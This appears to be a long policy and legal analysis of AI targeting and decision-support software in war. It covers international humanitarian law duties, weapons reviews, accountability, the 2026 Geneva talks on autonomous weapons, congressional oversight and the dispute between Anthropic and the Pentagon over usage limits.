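If doubt remains after these checks, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat a person as a civilian. A similar presumption protects houses, schools and other buildings that normally serve civilian purposes, and it would probably cover a grain warehouse. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers these presumptions. When Britain ratified it, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains. The Pentagon long denied in its law of war manual that customary law included such a presumption. Since revising the manual in 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

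More than a third of the people on the hypothetical list of suspected fighters were civilians, so on any of these readings a name on it needs more evidence before a strike. The answer is less clear for Lavender, which Israeli staff reportedly found to be 90 per cent accurate. But the duty to verify comes before the question of doubt. If officers spent 20 seconds on a name, as some of them say and the IDF denies, when they could have checked further, they breached that duty however accurate the list was.

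Proportionality is harder to hand over to software. A program can forecast how many people will be near a target, but whether their deaths would be excessive depends on the military advantage of the strike, and deaths and military advantage have no common unit. The law also requires this judgment for each attack. Commanders who rely on a standing permission to kill up to 15 civilians for any junior fighter skip it, even though killing a particular fighter may achieve almost nothing. The same number would be easier to defend as a threshold above which staff must refer the case to a superior, which is how American commands use their thresholds.

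Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. But new information can enter a software system without reaching a person. A drone might photograph children in the warehouse yard at 10:15, and the platform might store the picture without alerting the officer who could recall the aircraft. Arguably the children's presence has not become apparent to anyone, but the Protocol also requires constant care to spare civilians, and a commander who accepts a workflow without such an alert may have breached that duty well before the strike.

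### Does the law require a human decision?

No treaty on the conduct of war explicitly requires a human in the loop. An anti-personnel landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and states that haven't joined the 1997 ban may still use such mines, subject to legal restrictions.

Many lawyers nevertheless derive a need for human judgment from the existing rules. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models on military decisions, is one of several works that read Article 57 as requiring humans to plan and decide attacks and to be able to intervene. The argument starts from the words "those who plan or decide". A program can't owe a duty or stand trial, so these words must refer to people. Their duties require them to judge what is feasible and what is excessive, and a person who simply adopts the software's answer hasn't done so.

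Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, find wide agreement on the weaker claim that people may rely on machines to inform these judgments only to the extent that they can still reasonably foresee and control a weapon's effects. States and lawyers disagree about where that limit is.

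The opposing view is that Article 57 determines who is answerable for an attack and leaves open how they reach their decisions. On this view, a commander who knows a system's test results, understands its limits and uses it in a suitable place has planned and decided the attack, even if the machine picks the moment. If software verifies targets better than a tired analyst, the duty to do everything feasible to verify them might even require its use. Blanchard and Bruun cite sources including a 2019 American working paper for the point that the law doesn't prohibit relying on software in this way.

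The opponents are probably right about the text of the law. The ICRC (2026) has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests it doesn't think the existing ones are enough. But the opponents' argument only helps a commander who has seen test results for the conditions at hand. An officer who approves a target without any idea how often the software is wrong has a weak case on either view.

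### Weapon, means or method?

Governments could answer some of these questions before a war through weapons reviews. Article 36 of the Protocol requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to do these reviews. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous the reviews are.

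The United States and Israel both review weapons, but the US government says it does so as policy and that Article 36's review requirement isn't customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that its weapons are lawful but doesn't accept a legal obligation to conduct them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think the duty arguably binds both countries as custom. That is difficult to maintain when so few parties to the treaty comply with the duty. Buchan relies instead on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law of war, which binds every state. He argues that a state can't meet this duty without reviewing a weapon before fielding it, though the review can be narrower than Article 36 requires.

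It is also disputed whether targeting software needs a review at all. The Protocol doesn't define its terms, but the usual definitions are roughly these:

| Term | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon or weapon system | Something that can carry out an attack, with the parts integral to it | Israel's Iron Dome, from detection to interception |
| Means of warfare | Equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack | Lavender and the Gospel, in Buchan's view |
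| Method of warfare | The general way in which a force uses weapons or means | Attacks by swarms of drones |

Buchan counts Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" as means of warfare because they help officers identify whom and what to attack, even though people make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate wouldn't count. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC would also review decision-support systems if they are built into a weapon platform or influence how a force uses its weapons. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a legal review should depend on a system's intended use and foreseeable effects, so it can cover software with no physical form.

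The US reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so Maven could go unreviewed unless American lawyers regard it as an integral part of the launchers it sends orders to. Buchan's test would cover Maven's targeting tools but not every program in a headquarters.

Even a strict review might not have prevented much of the harm in Gaza. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass such a review, because the problem is mostly how the military used them. Reviewers assess a system's normal or expected use, and a tool that suggests names for careful study can be lawful. But if a force expects to approve names in seconds, reviewers should treat that as the expected use.

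Buchan proposes that reviewers attach conditions to a system's use. In his example, an armed driverless vehicle distinguishes civilians from combatants well at low speed on firm ground but badly at high speed in bad weather, so reviewers tell commanders when they may use it. For Lavender, reviewers could set a minimum score and require evidence from a source that the program hadn't used. Reviewers who can't get a satisfactory explanation of how a system works can also insist on direct human control. A state could thus make a human in the loop a legal condition for one system, although no treaty requires it in general.

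### What a review would have to test

Reviewers can set sensible conditions only if somebody has tested the system. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that militaries are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that in practice they are now testing it on the battlefield.

Shoker and Dorsey think the gap is widest for large language models. The companies that build them set most of their own safety standards, and the tests that determine whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decision support. They mostly test models in static settings, whereas people in a targeting cell work under time pressure and within a hierarchy. Many models are also optimised to keep users engaged, which can encourage users to defer to them.

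They therefore want militaries to test the model, data, screens, people, command structure and pace together. The table gives an example test for each part.

| Part | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Model | Have it summarise 500 old target folders and count the facts it drops or invents |
| Data and screens | Enter an outdated record and see whether the screen shows its age |
| People | Plant wrong targets and compare how many reviewers catch with and without the software |
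| Command structure | Have a junior analyst object to a target and see whether the commander hears of it |
| Pace | Repeat the other tests at 300 and at 5,000 targets a day |

Shoker and Dorsey also want states to prove before deployment that a system can operate within the law. This is a demanding standard, since no military proved the same of the analysts and spreadsheets the software replaces. A fairer standard would require the system to make fewer unlawful mistakes than the old process.

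Test results also go out of date. Suppliers retrain their models, and a force may have to switch to another company's model mid-war for political reasons. The Cove gives the example of the US government's break with Anthropic in February 2026, and proposes a new legal review whenever somebody updates, retrains or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. Assaad and Dorsey agree that one review before fielding isn't enough. They add that a system's purpose can change over time, as Maven's did when a video-analysis tool became a targeting tool.

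Buchan rejects continuous review. He would require a new review only after a material change, such as when software that defended a network starts attacking enemy networks. A lighter drone with the same function wouldn't need one.

This works for hardware, but a language model can keep its function and still get worse. Suppose a model dropped an important fact from 10 of the 500 test summaries before an update and from 25 afterwards. The difference is probably not due to chance, and at 5,000 summaries a day, the model would produce 250 flawed ones instead of 100. Militaries would have to repeat the test after every update, because they couldn't otherwise know whether the change was material.

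### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Suppose the warehouse held only grain and the strike killed the baker's family. An analyst accepted the software's label, an intelligence officer checked the folder, a lawyer advised on it, a commander approved the strike and a crew carried it out. Discussing a similar case, Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) asks whether the commander, the analyst or the programmer should answer for the result, and argues that existing law leaves an "accountability void". That is a fair concern about criminal law, but it is too broad a description of the law as a whole.

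In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove what a particular person knew and intended. Britain and Australia have joined the International Criminal Court, but the United States and Israel have not. The court's statute makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway. It is disputed whether the International Criminal Court could do the same.

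Perhaps none of the people in the example meets either standard. The analyst relied on a model that had tested well, the officer relied on the analyst, the lawyer relied on the folder, and the commander relied on all three. If each had good reason to trust the previous step, nobody knowingly took a serious risk, even though together they killed a family. Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands problem". It gets worse when nobody can explain why the software produced a particular output.

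A commander who approves 1,000 targets, knowing that usually 2 per cent of such targets are wrong, can be almost certain that some of the strikes will hit civilians. Yet the commander also reasonably believes that any one target is probably valid. Prosecutors normally have to prove a state of mind about a particular attack, and it is unclear whether knowing the error rate of a list would be enough.

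Relying on a record is no longer reasonable once someone has warned that it needs checking. CNN's sources claim that senior commanders ignored alerts about old intelligence before the strike on Minab. If they did, those alerts would be better evidence of recklessness than anything about the software.

Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' breaches. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol require them to prevent and repress these breaches, and they can be punished if they knew of one, or should have known from the information they had, and did nothing. But software isn't a subordinate, so if no person under the commander committed a crime, the commander may not be liable under these articles. The articles would be more useful against a commander who learned that reviewers were approving names in seconds and let them continue.

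State responsibility avoids most of these obstacles because it doesn't require a guilty individual. Under the Protocol and customary law, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and the question is whether the state as a whole took the feasible precautions. The state can't excuse itself by showing that the analyst, the database manager and the commander each had only part of the information, since all three worked for it. It can't blame the program either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons have affirmed that nobody can transfer accountability to machines.

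A state isn't liable for every mistake, though. If its forces did everything feasible to verify a target and still hit the wrong building, they haven't breached the duty to verify. Even a clear breach may go unpunished, because international courts can usually hear a case only if the accused state has consented, and state immunity blocks most claims in other countries' courts.

### Three states and one strike

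The Cove describes an Australian commander who receives a target recommendation from a partner's model at 2:47 a.m., with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. To see what the law requires of each ally, suppose the target is the warehouse, American staff run the software, and Britain supplied the phone intercept.

The British data place the phone within 200 metres of a point near the warehouse. The phone belongs to the baker next door. The American software links the phone to the warehouse and omits the margin of error, so the Australian commander sees only a dot and a score. An Australian aircraft destroys the warehouse, which contains no drones.

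Britain had to check that its data were correct and pass on their date and margin of error. If it did both, it probably broke no rule. The American staff had to check the link between the phone and the building. If they helped to plan this strike, the customary duty to verify applied to them directly, and they couldn't describe their role as mere technical support.

Australia had the heaviest duty because its commander decided on the attack. The Cove suggests five questions that the legal officer should ask, the first of which is whether the target is lawful on the evidence the Australians hold independently of the AI. In this case they had no such evidence. The 90-second limit is no excuse, because the warehouse wasn't going to move and the commander could have waited for a new image. If the target had been a launcher about to fire, the limit might have been a good defence.

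If Australia had adopted the software for its own forces, it should also have reviewed it beforehand. Buchan stresses that a state acquiring a system can't rely on the seller's assurances or on another state's review, and Britain says it conducts its own reviews even for equipment already in service elsewhere. NATO isn't a party to the Protocol, so the members that are parties can't assume that the alliance's purchase of Maven fulfils their own duty to review it.

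A state can also be responsible for helping another to break the law. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and the International Court of Justice treated it as customary law in 2007. Assistance is unlawful if the helping state knows the circumstances that make the other state's act wrongful, and if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also intend to assist the wrongful act. If so, most allies would not be responsible under this rule.

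Sending one accurate intercept in good faith doesn't meet this test. It would be different if Britain had seen the Americans leave out the margin of error in ten earlier strikes, knew that several had hit civilians as a result, and kept sending phone locations without objecting. The same applies to software. Selling a targeting platform to an ally that mostly uses it lawfully is unlikely to be enough, but retraining its models every night for a campaign that the supplier knows to be unlawful could be.

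The ICRC would hold allies to more than this, because it reads the duty to "ensure respect" as requiring states to use their influence to stop violations by their partners. The United States rejects that reading. Under the ICRC's reading, Britain would have to raise the matter after the first bad strike it learned of, and stop sending the data if nothing changed.

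## How far do international pledges on military AI bind?

None of the international pledges on military AI is legally binding, and no outside body checks whether governments keep them. The broadest pledges cover targeting software such as Maven but set few concrete limits. The only pledges that might become a treaty deal with autonomous weapons, so the treaty might leave out much targeting software.

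### Four sets of pledges

NATO set out six principles of responsible use in its AI strategy of October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to all AI that allies use for defence, from maps at headquarters to armed drones. Governability, for example, means that staff can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principle of responsibility relies on "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is as vague as the American standard for weapons. In 2022 NATO created a review board to help turn the principles into a certification standard. The board can advise allies but can't stop them from fielding a system.

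The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the riskiest uses, developers should test each system for a defined purpose, and users should learn about automation bias. An officer with that training might check a recommended target more carefully. However, the declaration doesn't set a minimum time for that check or specify what share of deliberately planted errors reviewers should catch.

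The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain began in The Hague in the same month. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there, while Israel attended but didn't endorse it. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a longer "Blueprint for Action" but China did not. Neither country signed the declaration at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, according to Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*. She writes that the Biden administration led the early global dialogue on military AI and that the Trump administration has since "torpedoed" such efforts.

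The UN General Assembly has addressed the subject in two sets of resolutions. One concerns military AI in general and, as Pearson describes it, mainly encourages dialogue. The other concerns autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such resolutions are only recommendations, even when a large majority supports them.

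The last row of the table is about the text that came out of talks in Geneva in September 2026.

| Pledge | Legally binding? | Covers decision-support systems? | Who verifies compliance? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | No | Yes | Each ally, with advice from NATO | No set penalty |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes | Each endorsing state | No set penalty |
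| Summit declarations (2023–2026) | No | Yes | Each endorsing state | No set penalty |
| UN resolutions on military AI | No | Yes | Nobody | No set penalty |
| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | No, or only indirectly | Nobody | No set penalty |
| Geneva elements on autonomous weapons (2026) | No, apart from existing law that they restate | Disputed | Each state | Nothing beyond existing law |

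A government that breaks one of these pledges can still face criticism from allies, voters or the press. But its critics first have to find out what happened, and the approval logs they need for that are usually secret.

### What Geneva agreed in 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, each of which binds the states that join it. Existing protocols include those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol.

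In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in a briefing that this was its first three-year mandate (Dutch government, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). The parties had hoped the group would finish before the end of 2025, but it needed all three years.

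The UN's Group of Governmental Experts dropped much of its draft to reach consensus. On 3 September 2026 the chair announced that he had deleted a whole paragraph over the choice between "shall" and "should". Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing. An automatic transcript records the exchange (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

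Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other deletions and blames them on states "including Russia and the United States". The final text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch doesn't say which state objected to which word, but NATO's members, including the United States, had accepted reliability, explainability and traceability as principles in 2021. At least some governments seem to accept these words more readily in a document that can't become a treaty.

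The group adopted its report on 4 September. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, a statement that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on accountability. Turkey, a NATO member, joined the consensus only after putting its own reading on record. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the elements create no new legal obligations, that "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and that the text doesn't require constant direct human control.

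In November, the convention's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The experts can now draft the instrument itself, whereas their old mandate covered only its elements. But the parties did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and in 2028 they could still adopt a non-binding document or nothing.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Anews reports that procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how states implement the existing convention. A binding protocol on AI might therefore not get much more scrutiny than the pledges in the table, unless it had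 its own verification system.

### Where the allies stand

The allies disagree on whether to negotiate binding rules. Belgium, a NATO member, joined Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing such negotiations. Turkey doesn't want the experts' work to lead to a treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the binding approach, but gives no separate reasons for Israel.

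The United States gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in an automatic transcript titled United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The US delegate praised the agreed elements but said the experts needed more time to work out how the existing law of war applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about each state's practice.

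These questions are sensible. Lawyers disagree, for instance, about whether a retrained model needs a new review. But Austria had already argued at the same meeting that another round of discussion wouldn't settle what the experts had failed to settle in September. Delay also has consequences, since militaries keep fielding new systems while the experts talk.

Britain, which used to consider the existing law of war sufficient, has moved a little. The defence minister, Luke Pollard, said in a parliamentary answer reported in UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an instrument. The experts are to consider how existing law applies, what measures would put it into practice and whether states need to codify or develop it. Pollard also repeated the promise of "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has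 accepted a process that might recommend a treaty, but it hasn't committed to a treaty and could still object in 2028.

France told the September meeting that it could support a mandate to negotiate, but would also work with others on a mandate that everyone could accept. Germany called the text an "excellent result", although it wanted more in it. Australia, Canada and Japan found the chair's draft of 3 September broadly acceptable.

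Supporters of binding rules could win a vote, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule. In September, 76 states favoured negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (about 55 per cent). By November, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, told states in August that they could take another procedural route if consensus failed. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. South Africa, which favours negotiations, and South Korea warned against splitting the work between forums.

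The best argument for waiting came from Singapore, which said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building and using autonomous weapons stayed out. The mine ban partly supports this, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined it. Members can also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do in 2025 because of the threat from Russia. But they had to give formal notice, explain their reasons publicly and wait six months. The United States stepped back from the summit declarations just by not signing the next one.

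### Would targeting software count?

Paragraph 25 of the September report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A list of 5,000 proposed targets isn't a weapon, and an officer who has to approve each one is intervening. An instrument based on this wording could therefore regulate a drone that picks out one lorry by itself but leave out a platform that proposes thousands of buildings, even though a wrong setting in the platform could affect hundreds of homes, while an error by the drone may kill the lorry's driver.

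The simplest reason for the limit is that the convention is about weapons, and its parties asked the experts to discuss lethal autonomous ones. The US delegation also wanted a description that was neither too broad nor too narrow and that captured what is distinctive about these weapons. India said new rules shouldn't impede legitimate research, and Turkey made a similar point about research, development and industry.

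In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari uses a military weather station to show what could go wrong with a broad description of a weapon system. The station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it. If every useful source of data counted as part of the weapon, the rules would cover a large share of an army's computers.

That is a good reason to leave out the weather station, but a weaker one to leave out software that nominates a building as a target and sends its coordinates to a launcher, because that software affects who dies much more directly.

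The text may also cover more than some governments intended. The December 2025 draft, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final text only requires them to be "operating together". The chair said the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, a sensor may find a target, a program may check it and another machine may attack, and the machines doing each job can change from hour to hour. Under a literal reading of the final text, a program could count as part of an autonomous weapon because it is capable of contributing to such an attack.

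On 4 September the chair stated on the record that only a system's capabilities matter, not its purpose. Of the three ways of striking the warehouse, the searching drone is clearly an autonomous weapon by that standard. The timed veto very probably is too, since the software and launcher can strike if the supervisor does nothing.

The quick approval is harder to classify. If a setting on the platform can turn off the need for approval, the software and launcher are arguably capable of striking without a person, even when nobody uses that setting. They lack that capability if the launcher accepts an order only after an officer has signed it. As a useful side effect, a future instrument would therefore give governments that want Maven excluded from it a reason to make the approval step hard to remove.

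The chair also explained an exception. The description apparently doesn't cover a system that attacks a specific group of targets that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. The description still applies if people only name a class, such as drone stores, and the system decides which buildings belong to it.

Suppose, however, that software proposes 40 buildings as targets, an officer approves the whole list at once, and the military fires missiles at all 40. The officer has formally determined the group of targets, though the software did nearly all the choosing. The chair's explanation in the United Nations transcript doesn't settle whether approving a machine's list counts as determining the targets. The experts could settle this in the next two years by requiring the officer to examine evidence for each target before approving it.

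Even if the agreed elements covered Maven, its users might not have to change much. Italy's delegate noted that the elements allow people to exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". The text also no longer requires a person to verify the software's targets, so an officer's click might be enough.

The effect on weapons reviews could be more important. Sari points out that parts of a network might need a review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I if they belong to an autonomous weapon, though he isn't sure the experts intended this. Britain and Australia would then have to review software they might now treat as office equipment. The United States and Israel, which aren't parties to the protocol, could answer, as Turkey did, that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations.

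### Do soft pledges change anything?

Governments can agree on non-binding pledges quickly, and these pledges cover decision support, whereas more than ten years of talks in Geneva have produced no treaty even on autonomous weapons. The pledges also give allies a common vocabulary. If a British buyer and an American supplier both use "traceability" to mean a record of which model proposed a target, they can require that record in a contract. The supplier then has a legal duty to provide it, even though the principle itself is not legally binding.

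Training and peer pressure could work in a similar way. The United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states put the law into practice, and India wants a forum to discuss how states apply the agreed elements. If one ally reported that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of planted errors, officials in other countries might have to explain why they had never measured how many their own reviewers catch.

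Critics of soft pledges can argue that the pledges permit what militaries already do. Governments write them, often in the language of their own policies, and can then cite their signatures as proof of restraint. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that states should choose its "forms and methods" themselves. If they do, it's hard to think of a practice that would break a pledge of human control. The 20-second approval of the warehouse is compatible with the wording of most of the pledges in the table, though it is hard to reconcile with NATO's "judgment and care" and the Political Declaration's provision on automation bias training.

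The best evidence on how far these pledges bind comes from one government's internal rules, the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets. The Government Accountability Office's survey suggests that principles without penalties can have some effect, but that many teams will follow them only partly. An international pledge is probably weaker, because it reaches programme managers only through national policy.

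We would learn more from a case in which an international pledge made a military cancel, delay or redesign targeting software. Pearson asks whether these agreements have any impact on the ground when the most powerful states sideline them, but she gives no example of a programme that changed because of an agreement. The better-known cases, in which Google left Project Maven and special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven's early software, had other causes. Militaries rarely announce what they decide not to build, so a pledge could have stopped a project without outsiders hearing of it.

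Allies could make the effects of their pledges easier to see. NATO, for example, could require every purchase of targeting software to meet its certification standard and publish how many systems had failed or needed changes. The public could then see whether any supplier had ever lost a contract because of the principles, without learning anything about a particular target.

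## Who outside the chain of command can limit the use of these systems?

Legislatures, courts, suppliers and voters all have some power over military AI, but few of them can see how a force uses it. The US Congress probably has the most, since it can write binding rules and withhold money.

### What the Senate panel approved

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy and authorises spending. According to the Arms Control Association, the text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons.

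The table applies the clauses that touch targeting to a strike on the warehouse.

| Clause | Effect on the warehouse strike | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Somebody has to judge the target | The Pentagon's directive uses the same vague phrase |
| Operators can supervise and can intervene or end the action | An officer can stop the order | A one-minute timed veto might be enough |
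| A fail-safe allows manual control | Staff can take over if the software fails | Whether enough trained staff remain |
| Controllers get adequate monitoring data | The screen might have to show the image's date | What counts as adequate |
| The system keeps records of target-selection data and logic | An investigator can trace how the baker's phone got linked to the warehouse | Who may read the records |
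| Testers use realistic conditions and adversaries who adapt | Tests include decoys and camouflage | Who pays, since the Pentagon's budget request cuts the testing office's money by two-thirds |
| A repository collects failures and near misses | A strike cancelled at the last minute could count | Whether staff report their own mistakes |

The clause on records would probably help most, because an investigator can't reconstruct a decision that nobody recorded. But it's unclear whether Maven would be covered when it only recommends targets.

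The draft would also write the existing senior reviews of autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon, which is rewriting Directive 3000.09, can drop a review from the directive on its own, but only Congress can repeal a statute. Another clause would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

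None of this binds anyone until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the committee approved its draft by 18 votes to 9. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50–46 in favor of starting debate, short of the 60 needed. The dispute that held up the AI clauses was about other issues. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, gave the war with Iran and the bill's cost as reasons.

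The House passed its own version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). That version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The earlier committee draft also included a framework for deploying AI models faster (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). In September the watchdog group POGO (2026) called the bill "almost done", but there is no confirmation that the Senate panel's clauses had become law by early December.

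Congress can also pressure officials. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Lawmakers could similarly restrict travel until officials provide error rates or an overdue report.

### What members of Congress can find out

Members of Congress don't need a security clearance to receive classified information, but the executive branch largely decides what to show them. The defence committees see classified budgets and get closed briefings. The defence secretary can limit reports on the most restricted programmes to the senior members of those committees. Members outside the committees may learn little about Maven beyond what the press has reported.

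Members of Congress who get a briefing usually can't repeat it in public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in a congressional debate, but their colleagues can still punish them for revealing secrets. A senator could know that a system often fails in bad weather and be unable to tell voters why she opposes it.

Members of Congress can also ask suppliers for information, but President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests about their work and to handle them jointly with the White House, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. If a committee asked Palantir how Maven displays old records, the company would presumably have to involve the White House before answering. The unanswered letters about the school in Minab show that Congress can do little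 with questions alone.

### Britain's Parliament

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems. It reported in December that the government's promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" hadn't lived up to reality. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI*, the committee called for:

- a definition of autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on a particular technology
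- meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life
- a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications
- more information for Parliament, and research into public attitudes

The government replied that it was already cautious. It said it was committed to human control and to "human political control" of nuclear weapons, and promised further guidance on putting its ethical principles into practice. It refused to adopt a definition, arguing that existing law already prohibited the behaviour that worried the committee. It also said that using a definition as the basis for a treaty banning certain systems would threaten British defence interests while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

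The second argument is weak, since the committee hadn't asked for such a treaty. A country can define a weapon to decide which of its own projects need extra checks. Peter Burt of Drone Wars UK wrote in a blog post, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the government had supported the recommendations that suited its plans and rejected the substantial challenges.

The ministry issued a rulebook, JSP 936, later in 2024. Britain has also accepted a description of autonomous weapons as part of the 2026 consensus in Geneva, although this isn't a national definition. The request for more information seems to have had the least effect. Parliament and the public know Asgard's purpose, suppliers and approximate budget. As far as public reporting shows, the ministry hasn't published the system's error rates or how long officers get to review a target.

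MPs can question ministers, and the Commons Defence Committee can hold inquiries, but ministers decide which military secrets to share. A separate committee sees secret material about the intelligence agencies, but most targeting by the armed forces is outside its remit. Parliament can therefore examine whether Asgard is affordable more easily than whether its target recommendations are right.

### Courts

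American courts rarely review military strikes. In 1998 US missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the government linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed the case because it would have required judges to second-guess the president's decision to attack. A suit by the owner of a wrongly bombed warehouse would probably also be dismissed, whether or not software had proposed the target.

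Courts are more willing to hear disputes about government contracts, and one such dispute has become the main legal test of whether a supplier can limit military use of its AI.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for military customers allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

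In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, and the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on the 27th. If he refused, the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label officials normally use for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

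The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth banned military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began a day later. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites CNBC reporting that the Pentagon used Claude to support the war.

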